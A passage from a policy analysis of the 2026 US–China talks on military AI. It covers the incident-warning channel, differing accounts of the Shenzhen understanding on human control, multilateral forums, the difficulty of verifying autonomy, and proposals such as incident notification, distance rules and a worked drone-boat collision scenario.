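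Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, or by mid-July at the latest. The next exchange with a clear public record came on 21 September, when Chinese state media reported that the two sides' teams had discussed AI during trade consultations (Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)).

Xi went to the White House three days later. Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026) reports that he asked for a relationship with moderate competition and manageable differences. According to the Chinese account, as reported in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), he told Trump that the two sides could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent misuse. The Americans announced a channel for the two countries to warn each other of serious AI incidents. The White House also said that both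 leaders preferred the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", shortened to SI, for AI in general. Chinese state media were still writing "artificial intelligence" in November.

The incident channel is the most practical thing the two governments have agreed on. But two days before the leaders met again in November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Bessent had described prompt warnings about serious incidents involving either side's models, but it is not clear that a failure in a weapon would count.

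The staffing matters because a warning could arrive too late. Suppose that a Chinese drone swarm, confused by unfamiliar light, leaves its exercise area and heads for an American destroyer 40 kilometres away at 120 kilometres an hour. The swarm would reach the ship in 20 minutes, but a warning from its unit would take 24 if it had to pass through six offices that each needed four minutes. A link between two naval headquarters might be quick enough. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met to create the dialogue. Both are economic officials.

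Bessent gave the fullest American description of the plan in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to share their methods for testing advanced models before release and for making sure that people stay in charge of them. This was a rare mention of testing, but it concerned models that companies release, and the wording does not extend to weapons, which armies field without releasing them.

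The next exchange in the dialogue was due by the end of November. It had not happened by the 17th, and neither government appears to have announced a separate session since. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen on the 19th, and both may count that as meeting the deadline. But a conversation between two presidents with a full agenda is a poor substitute for a meeting of specialists, who could spend a day comparing test methods.

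### What the two militaries discussed

Defence officials held separate talks in Washington on 2 and 3 November, when Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, met Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the PLA's office for international cooperation. They agreed on the importance of practical ways to communicate and discussed additional channels for managing a crisis, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), which relays the Pentagon's account. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Chinese and U.S. Defense Establishments Maintain Coordination on Dialogues at Different Levels* (2026), mentions avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation, but neither account mentions AI.

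UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, drawing on the South China Morning Post, calls this the group's first meeting, but the Chinese defence ministry counted it as the fourth. The discrepancy most likely arose because the meeting was the first since 26 September, when China's foreign ministry announced that the two sides would speed up work on a memorandum about crisis communication.

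Naval officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, while the presidents were in Shenzhen. They reviewed how both sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and chose topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). That account of their agenda does not mention AI either.

The two militaries meet regularly, but AI doesn't appear in the published record of their meetings. Economic officials and diplomats conduct the talks that cover it. Some of the military work may still be useful. If an autonomous vessel rammed a destroyer, both navies would need a working telephone line, whether or not it was set up with AI in mind. In the case CNN reported, a chatbot mistook a Chinese ship's cargo for nuclear components. If American troops had boarded the ship, someone would have had to explain the mistake to Beijing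 quickly, and a memorandum on crisis communication would have been more useful than a discussion of how companies test their models.

### Bessent's version of Shenzhen and Beijing's

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had "agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He counted the agreement among the major achievements of Trump's trip.

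The Chinese account of the day before has one sentence on AI. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control".

| | Bessent, 20 November | Chinese account, 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "any military decisions that SI makes" | AI in general |
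| What humans do | are "involved" | keep AI "under human control" |
| Threshold | no autonomy for "major military actions" | none |
| Standing | both presidents "agreed" | Xi said what the two countries should do |

Judging by the last row, Beijing appears to have neither confirmed nor denied the agreement. Chinese officials draft these accounts with care, and Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does record a joint decision on another subject, saying "the two sides agreed to map out an action plan" for their relationship. On AI, it gives only Xi's own view, which is compatible with what Bessent described. But a general wish to keep AI under control is not an agreement about military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

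Bessent's words cover far more than nuclear weapons, but Shenzhen is a weaker result than Lima in one respect. Each government separately published the Lima commitment in 2024, whereas an American diplomat who wanted to hold China to the Shenzhen understanding would have to quote an American television interview.

Trump's remarks do not make clear what he and Xi agreed. He told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulations, Mint reported. At the regional summit in Shenzhen he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation", while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). On 20 November he announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", which KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called a new position for him. He may accept rules made by two governments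 but not by many. But nobody has described the guardrails, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

Bessent's wording is loose. Taken literally, his first clause would require a person to take part in every military decision that AI makes, including the choice of each target, which would go well beyond the Pentagon's directive. His later version applies only to launching a "major military operation". Suppose a general orders an attack with 500 tank-hunting munitions that choose their own targets and have no abort link. The attack would satisfy the later version because a human was involved in launching it, whatever the munitions did afterwards. It would be harder to describe the munitions as under human control, in Xi's phrase, since nobody could stop them.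 But Xi's phrase does not mention weapons, and his officials have not applied it to any.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders could come to rely on a machine's recommendations under the pressure of war. Human involvement may itself guarantee little. In the case of the false report about the Chinese ship, an analyst was involved throughout, and only a later check by other people stopped the operation.

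### Larger forums

The United States and China have also met in forums open to many states, where they have taken different positions. In February 2023 the State Department launched a legally non-binding Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and it published a revised version that November. The declaration borrows heavily from the Pentagon's 2020 principles and deals with predictability more fully than anything the two governments have issued together. States that endorse it agree to test military AI rigorously within well-defined uses and throughout its life, to train users against automation bias, and to let their own defence personnel audit methods and data. More than fifty states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China had not.

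The first version also called for human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear weapons. The Americans dropped that sentence from the revision.

A second series of meetings, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), began in The Hague in the same month as the declaration. Both governments endorsed the first summit's call to action. Its supporters recognised that armies may fall behind if they adopt AI too slowly, and may cause harm by accident if they adopt it without enough research, testing and assurance.

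They have not done so since. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed blueprint and China declined. Its line on human control of nuclear weapons was broader than the one Xi accepted in Lima two months later. Beijing has not explained why it declined the blueprint but accepted the Lima line. It may have objected to the broader wording, or it may have preferred to make the promise to Washington directly. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, but neither the United States nor China did.

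The United States has retreated similarly in votes at the United Nations. In December 2023 the General Assembly passed its first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons by 152 votes to four, with 11 abstentions. The United States voted for it and China abstained. In November 2025 a committee of the Assembly approved a further resolution by 156 votes to five, and the United States voted against it.

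The two governments have found it easier to agree on civilian AI. Both signed the declaration of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, which lists transparency and explainability among the issues governments need to address. In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution at the UN General Assembly on safe and trustworthy AI, which covers only non-military systems.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is the strongest candidate to produce a treaty, and its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. The United States has preferred non-binding measures there. China has backed a binding ban in principle, but only on weapons that meet its five-part test, and almost no weapons do. A group of experts had until 2026 to finish its proposals, which the members were due to consider at a review conference in Geneva that November. The members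 decide by consensus, so either government could block a mandate to negotiate, and neither has an obvious reason to want a mandate on the other's terms.

### Why human control is the easier thing to agree on

When the two governments describe their meetings with each other, they mention human control much more often than testing. In the eight statements below, they never mention predictability or explainability, which worry many of their own officers.

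| Statement | Human control or involvement | Testing | Predictability or explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House on Woodside, November 2023 | no | no | no |
| Summaries of the Geneva talks, May 2024 | no | no | no |
| Both accounts of Lima, November 2024 | yes, for nuclear use | no | no |
| Both accounts of the defence talks, 2–3 November 2026 | no | no | no |
| Bessent's speech, 10 November 2026 | yes | yes, for commercial models | no |
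| Chinese account of Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | yes | no | no |
| Bessent's interview, 20 November 2026 | yes | no | no |
| Trump on "joint guardrails", 20 November 2026 | no | no | no |

The count covers only what officials published, and they may have discussed more in private. It also leaves out the meetings of May and September 2026, though Stan's headline on the September meeting quotes the phrase "always under human control".

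A government can promise human control without revealing anything, and each side can keep its own definition of control. To agree on testing, they would have to specify a number of trials, a set of conditions or an acceptable failure rate. An enemy who knows the conditions under which a weapon passed its tests can guess at those under which it did not. Testing also takes time, which Hegseth's strategy treats as the scarcest resource.

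But human control does not make up for a weapon being unpredictable. The Patriot crews of 2003 could have stopped their missiles, but they had no way to tell in time that the computer was wrong. A person who has to approve a machine-learning system's proposals is in the same position unless someone has found out beforehand when the system fails.

### Whether the talks have achieved anything

Sceptics regard most of this as image-building. Allen made that charge against China in 2022, and critics could now make it against both governments. Leaders want results to announce at a summit, and a promise to keep humans involved requires no sacrifice, offends nobody and cannot be checked. A National Public Radio report on KJZZ found that Trump's trip had produced more agreements to keep talking than concrete changes. Sceptics can also point out that Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command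 six days after Xi's visit to the White House, and that Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said that the understanding would not affect the competition for supremacy in AI.

The 2022 suspension is a reason to doubt that communication channels will stay open in a crisis. Beijing cut off military contacts in anger over Taiwan, at the moment when a mistake would have been most dangerous, and it could do the same with an AI channel.

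Advocates of talks answer that the sceptics expect too much too soon. Xiao Qian of CISS, whose views aisafetychina summarises, calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and wants the two countries to work on narrow problems where their interests clearly overlap. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants to extend the nuclear statement to other nuclear powers and add more detailed rules. On this view, even a vague statement is useful because officials can later ask what it means. Events since 2023 partly support this view. The leaders agreed that year to talk, their officials met six months later, and the nuclear statement followed six months after that. But such progress is easily lost, since it then took two years and a change of US president to restart the talks.

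Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says China would exchange incident reports and methods of evaluating models, but would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had designed alone. That may help explain why Beijing has stayed out of the Political Declaration, even though Chinese defence researchers would recognise most of its contents as their own concerns.

Allen objected to the absence of soldiers because Chinese diplomats cannot commit the PLA. The advocates' answer is that Xi can, because he chairs the Central Military Commission, and that Trump commands the American forces. A clear statement by the two leaders would therefore bind both militaries, even if a treasury secretary had prepared it. But Xi has made no clear public statement about weapons, and an officer in either army who wanted to follow the Shenzhen understanding would not know what it required.

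Talk alone can make a difference if both sides are already inclined to wait. In the game between two governments with new weapons, a believable assurance could keep both testing if the chance of a bad failure was 20 per cent, but not if it was 5 per cent. Statements of the kind made so far can at best help in the first case, and even there they give the other side nothing to believe or disbelieve. An American statement that "We will keep humans involved", for example, gives a Chinese planner no reason to think that the Americans will finish their trials.

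There is no public evidence that any of these talks has changed a weapon, a test or an order in either country. The nuclear statement comes closest, but it confirmed American policy, and outsiders cannot tell whether it changed anything in China. On the evidence so far, shared concern has led the two governments to meet and agree on wording, but not to discuss the transparency, explainability or predictability of machine-learning weapons.

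Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December. If both governments then publish the same sentence about military decisions, as they did about nuclear weapons in Lima, Bessent's account of Shenzhen will look much better supported.

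## What the two sides could agree on and check

The two governments have promised little that an officer could apply to a particular weapon, but scholars and former officials have made more specific proposals. Five directly concern machine-learning weapons: shared definitions, notification of AI incidents, exchange of testing methods, limits on how close autonomous craft may come to the other side's forces, and human approval for specified kinds of action.

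In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) treats the dialogue and incident channel announced in September 2026 as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as a hotline, that help rivals avoid misreading each other without limiting their arms. They come with no means of verification or enforcement, so each side would have to judge from its own observations whether the other was keeping its word. That would be much easier for some promises than for others.

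### Why autonomy is hard to verify

Nuclear arms control has relied on objects the other side could count, such as missile silos, but whether a weapon attacks on its own depends on its software. Two loitering munitions from one factory can have the same airframe, camera and warhead, and differ only in a setting that makes one wait for an operator's approval. If 50 technicians each need ten minutes to load new software onto a drone, they can change 1,000 drones in 200 minutes, so even an inspection of every drone could be out of date by the next morning.

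Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, describes two problems with checking compliance in his response to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a collection by members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. The same AI software may run on civilian and military networks, and an observer can hardly tell even which military drones or satellites use AI. Being open enough to prove compliance could also expose weaknesses to spies.

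Cryptography can partly help. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters a single weight in a model. China could hand over the fingerprint of a drone's software without revealing the software, and an inspector could later check that a drone held the same file. A match would not show how the drone behaves, or whether technicians replaced the file after the inspector left. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws on the history of nuclear verification to argue that technical work on such problems should begin now, even if a political opening seems unlikely.

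A drone's conduct is easier to check than its software. A destroyer's radar can show how close a drone came, whatever software was steering it. If drones passed American ships 300 times without breaking an agreed distance, the US Navy could be 95 per cent confident that they break it less than about once in 100 passes, provided the passes were independent and typical. But this evidence covers only peacetime, because the owner could load different software for a war.

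Negotiators can often replace a promise about a weapon's design with one about conduct.

| Promise about design | Nearest promise about conduct | How the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Our drone boats can avoid collisions | Our drone boats stay 3 km from your warships | Radar |
| Our swarms obey a recall order | Our swarms stay inside areas we announce beforehand | Radar and satellites |
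| A person approves every shot | Our uncrewed craft do not fire during routine encounters | Crews on the spot would probably notice a shot |

The substitutes are imperfect. A drone boat that keeps its distance from warships may still hit a fishing boat, and a ban on firing is stricter than a rule that a person must approve each shot. Promises about motives are even harder to check. Kimmel recalls in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that in 2015 the two governments agreed not to steal trade secrets through hacking "with the intent" of helping their companies. The agreement soon failed, and neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

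### Agreeing on what counts as an incident

The two sides would give up the least by agreeing on definitions. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a common definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) finds that the lack of a shared understanding of such terms already hinders work on norms for AI in nuclear forces.

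Kahl proposes a joint list of the ways systems fail, and agreed definitions of accidental, unauthorised and intentional disruption. The definitions affect what each side has to report. The legal scholar Li Qiang's definition of "loss of control" covers some errors that the American glossary's does not, so a duty to report every loss of control could require China to report an error that the United States would not have to.

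Agreed definitions would mean fewer arguments about words during a crisis. But both sides would reveal which failures worry them most, and a narrow definition could become an excuse for everything outside it, as critics say of China's five-trait test. Neither government could see how the other's officers applied the agreed text. An inexpensive trial would help, in which both teams classify the same 20 invented incidents and compare their answers. If they classify 12 alike, they could discuss the other eight next.

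Negotiators also have to decide which incidents to define first. A common method ranks risks by probability times seriousness, but Sisson notes that there is no accepted way to estimate the probability of an AI-powered military crisis. Her alternatives are to count foreseeable scenarios or to start with the technology closest to use, and she sees no basis for trusting any of the three methods more than the others. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's CISS prefers to start with mature systems while watching for immature ones that suddenly become usable. His approach seems sensible for drones at sea, which both navies already have.

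### Telling the other side when something goes wrong

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, gives the fullest plan for how the two countries could notify each other of incidents. The paper, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, proposes a standing body to define risks and incidents, exchange information about them routinely, set notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee military and civilian subgroups that include technical specialists. Existing defence channels, including the telephone link and the maritime talks, would handle military AI in the physical world.

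This would fill the main gap in the present arrangements, in which economic officials discuss AI and naval officers discuss collisions. The PLA would also have to take part, which it has refused to do before. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) proposes starting smaller, with designated emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. Xiao notes that the people who understand advanced AI mostly work in companies and universities, while governments have the authority to manage a crisis. A contact who could reach neither group quickly would be of little use.

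In his contribution to Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), Qi Haotian of Peking University wants the two sides to use the channel narrowly, to establish whether an AI-related anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading", and to leave blame for later. A short standard message would give the time window, what is affected, how sure the sender is about who caused the anomaly, any signs of spoofing, and the steps taken to contain it.

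A state that reports an accident may avoid retaliation, because the report gives the other side a reason to wait. But it also admits a fault, perhaps before knowing the cause, and reveals to a rival which system is unreliable. An attacker could abuse the channel by calling its first strike an accident. Someone could also fake a message, so Kahl wants the two sides to agree on ways to authenticate voice and text.

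Neither government could tell whether the other had concealed an accident on its own test range. The duty to notify would be easier to check if it covered only incidents that the other side could notice and misread, because a missing notification would then be obvious. Kahl's proposal to announce swarm exercises beforehand and share safety lessons afterwards could also be checked only in part. Radar or satellites might reveal a large unannounced exercise, but they could not show whether a government had shared its lessons honestly.

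Experts disagree about whether the talks should begin with weapons. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls military AI the most tractable part of the agenda because both countries want to avoid unintended escalation. Sun, writing in the same collection as Qi, advises against rushing into substantive military dialogue and sees more room for dialogue in civilian fields. On either view, the two countries could reasonably start by notifying each other of accidents, since this requires very little discussion of what the weapons can do.

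### Helping a rival test its weapons

Kahl suggests that the two sides exchange their principles for testing AI in weapons, sensors and command systems, along with documents that describe the testing process, "not code". These documents could cover who runs the tests, how independent the testers are, and when engineers must repeat the tests. Qi thinks limited sharing of testing practices may be possible in future.

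The United States would reveal relatively little, because its directive on autonomous weapons is already public, and it would learn something about PLA procedures it cannot now read. China might gain more in practice, since its researchers complain about the lack of common testing standards. But the PLA has reason to be wary. Former American officials told Chow (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026) that safety talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. That would help make the case for talks in Washington but not in Beijing, where a social media account affiliated with state television has warned that they could become a means of containing China (The Korea Times, *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, 2026).

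Help with testing can also make the rival's weapons better. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University points out in *MAD problem* that it is hard to separate data for monitoring safety from information important for AI development. For example, a report that a tank classifier fails in brown smoke would help a safety officer restrict the classifier's use. But engineers could also use the report to improve the classifier, and an enemy could use it to hide tanks in brown smoke.

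During the Cold War, American scientists shared information with the Soviet Union about technology for preventing unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The best-known device is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a warhead from being armed without a code. The lock doesn't make a warhead more accurate or powerful, so Washington could make an unauthorised launch less likely without making a Soviet attack more destructive. However, a government that trusts its locks may feel able to spread its weapons more widely. Unlike a lock, better testing makes a target recogniser both safer and more effective, because the recogniser mistakes fewer harvesters for tanks.

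The trade-off can be written as a rule. Suppose help reduces the chance of a dangerous accident with the rival's weapon from *p*₀ to *p*₁. Let *H* be the harm such an accident would do to the country giving the help, *w* the chance of a war in which the rival uses the weapon, and *B* the extra harm the improved weapon would then do. Sharing is worthwhile if:

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *H* > *w* × *B*

To use invented figures, if the help cuts the chance of an accident from 20 to 5 per cent, and *H* is 60 points and *B* is 100, the help saves 9 points on average and is worthwhile if the chance of war is below 9 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures, but the rule explains why two sensible officials can disagree about the same exchange when one worries about a collision next year and the other about a war over Taiwan.

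The calculation also assumes that the rival fields the same number of weapons either way. In the earlier game between two governments, both fielded their weapons early when the chance of failure was low enough, so help that makes a weapon safe enough to field could increase the number of armed machines at sea.

The two sides can reduce the risk of improving each other's weapons by choosing safety practices that control a weapon's use but add little to its performance. They could compare what a drone does when it loses its radio link, how quickly it responds to a stop order, and whether its owner repeats trials after retraining. Lists of deceptive targets and methods for recognising ships in bad weather are much more sensitive. *MAD problem* also raises the possibility of common tests for dangerous behaviour in models, with each country keeping its results private. Each would learn what the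 other claims to look for, but neither could confirm that the other had run the tests or acted on the results.

### Keeping a distance and asking a person

A rule could set a minimum distance between autonomous craft and the other side's forces. Sun suggests contested waters as one place for preventive rules and joint exercises. The rule would have to cover every uncrewed craft, because nobody can see whether software or a distant operator is steering. Even a modest distance would give a crew useful time, since a drone boat travelling at 60 kilometres an hour takes 30 seconds to cover 500 metres and three minutes to cover three kilometres.

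A rule keeping drones a fixed distance from warships would make it harder for both navies to follow each other closely. They might also use the rule to claim water. If drones had to stay at least three kilometres from every warship, ten ships spaced well apart could close about 280 square kilometres to them, including the waters around a disputed reef. In US-Soviet talks on naval incidents in the early 1970s, Moscow wanted fixed minimum distances and Washington refused. A compromise might set a minimum distance only for craft on a collision course, and radar could check that too.

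Kahl proposes a pledge that a person must authorise any use of weapons in peacetime encounters, including by AI-enabled craft. Such encounters include fighters intercepting a patrol aircraft or one ship shadowing another. The pledge is narrower than the understanding that Bessent described after Shenzhen, but an officer would know much better when it applied. If both sides followed it, a machine could not start a fight on its own, and neither side would have to give up swarms in wartime.

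The hardest part is automatic defence. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 15 kilometres in 50 seconds, so captains would want an exception for incoming missiles. This exception could allow errors like those behind the Patriot losses of 2003. The two navies might require crews to keep such defences off automatic during routine encounters unless they had a specific warning of attack. That would make an accidental shot less likely but slow the response to a real surprise attack.

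Other proposals concern the use of AI against nuclear command systems. In recommendations reported by The Straits Times, Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. A general could still order one under that rule. Kahl goes further and proposes a pledge not to use AI to interfere with those systems at all.

A country under attack can see a shot and may detect a network intrusion, but it cannot see who authorised either. Sun warns that the human role in many systems has shrunk to formal approval, and says that control must be demonstrable. The fingerprint method could help here too. Each navy could record who approved what, send the other the fingerprint of that day's record, and show the record itself only after an incident. The other side could then check that nobody had changed the record since the fingerprint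 was sent, but not whether an entry was false from the start or whether the person who pressed "approve" had looked at the screen.

### How earlier agreements lasted

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is the most encouraging precedent because it regulated conduct rather than the number or quality of ships. It barred ships from simulating attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, and a captain could see when a gun was turning towards him. The two navies exchanged information about collisions through their attachés and reviewed the agreement every year.

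That rule would need some adapting for drones. A loitering munition has no barrel to point, and its camera may track a ship without any visible movement. The closest equivalent would be a ban on flying an attack path towards the other side's vessels.

Lonergan recounts in War on the Rocks that American and Soviet leaders also had a hotline from 1963, which the Americans used during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1987 the two governments added nuclear risk reduction centres, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber incidents, so a channel built for one technology can serve for another. But such measures are easy to abandon. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. Lonergan argues that departures from expected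 behaviour can still give early warning.

China and the United States signed their own Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in 1998. It set up regular talks, but detailed rules for encounters at sea and in the air followed only in 2014 and 2015. The agreement did not prevent the April 2001 collision between a Chinese fighter and an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft, which killed the Chinese pilot. China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. In August 2022, China cut off the maritime talks along with other military contacts, and the talks resumed only in April 2024. As Godek and Elmgren stress, the talks have lasted, but they were unavailable during some of the tensest months.

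A hotline can also go unanswered. Kimmel notes that the PLA did not connect a call from the American defence secretary during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". An AI hotline would have the same problem unless the leaders authorised duty officers in advance to exchange a few facts.

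*AI Dialogue with China*, from the American think tank R Street, draws a more general warning from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships until Japan withdrew. It recommends talking but signing nothing, because a country can leave a treaty or cheat while appearing to comply, and AI makes cheating cheap and hard to detect. This is a strong argument against a treaty limiting the software inside weapons. It is much weaker against a duty to report collisions or keep a distance, because a government that keeps such a promise loses little military power if the other side breaks it.

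### A collision in the South China Sea

Suppose that one night an American drone boat rams a Chinese frigate in the South China Sea and injures four sailors. Eleven more boats with the same software are nearby. Nobody knows yet whether the boat misread the frigate's lights, lost its steering, received false satellite signals or followed an order.

Without a channel, the frigate's captain sees an attack and eleven boats that might also attack. The American commander suspects the software and sends the other boats away to the east. He means to reassure the captain, who may instead think the Americans are clearing the area before firing missiles. War on the Rocks' *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* describes a similar misunderstanding in a 2010s crisis simulation. The American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines to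 show restraint, and the Chinese team thought the carrier was moving to a safer position from which to attack. In the drone case, the captain might fire on a boat that turned the wrong way, and the Americans would then have to decide whether to defend the rest.

With a working channel, an American duty officer sends Qi's short message at 2.25. The officer reports that one boat collided at 2.10, the cause is unknown, nobody ordered an attack, there is no sign yet of spoofing, and the other eleven boats will stop by 2.35. The frigate's radar shows the boats stopping. A Chinese duty officer confirms receipt and says the frigate will hold its fire unless a boat approaches.

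The stop is what makes the message believable. Suppose the captain first puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 20 per cent. If an attacker would send the same words as readily as an honest commander, the words alone should leave his estimate at 20 per cent. Now suppose that a commander whose boat had an accident would send the message and stop all the boats 80 per cent of the time, while an attacker would do so only 10 per cent of the time, because he would lose momentum:

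chance of an attack = (0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.80) ≈ 3%

The channel works here because the other side can check within minutes whether the boats do what the message says. It would fail if the American officer needed two hours to get permission to send the message, if the Chinese officer could not reply, or if the faulty boats did not stop when ordered. In the last case a second message would be even more urgent, since the Chinese crew might have to sink the boats.

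The two sides would still argue over who was to blame, and China might recover the boat and study its software. In December 2016 the Chinese navy seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines and returned it five days later, after diplomatic contacts and without any special arrangement for AI. A channel for AI incidents may therefore add little when one slow machine goes astray. It matters more when many machines share a fault, because the other side needs to know at once whether the others will do the same thing.

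At the next maritime talks, the two navies could compare radar tracks and times without exchanging the boat's model weights. The detailed error log Sun proposes would help if each navy kept one and was willing to release the relevant entry.

### How to tell whether dialogue is working

A good early sign of progress would be a named contact in each military, authorised to send and answer a short factual message at any hour, with regular drills that both governments confirm. Average reply times in those drills would be better evidence than the wording of a joint statement. Another meeting or statement would be weak evidence because, as Lonergan warns, negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself.

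Behaviour at sea would be stronger evidence, though a single year's figures could mislead. If dangerous encounters with uncrewed craft fell from 20 to 10 while the total number of encounters stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. It would be hard to dismiss a fall that lasted several years in both navies' records, or a published order from either military requiring its crews to keep drones at an agreed distance or to get a person's approval before firing.

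Two kinds of unplanned events would be harder tests of the channel. After an accident it could have concealed, a government would have to report it anyway. During a serious dispute over Taiwan, the maritime talks would have to continue and the duty officers would have to keep answering calls. The channel will have failed at its purpose if the PLA again leaves an American call unanswered, or if the Pentagon reports a collision only after Chinese ships have found the wreck.
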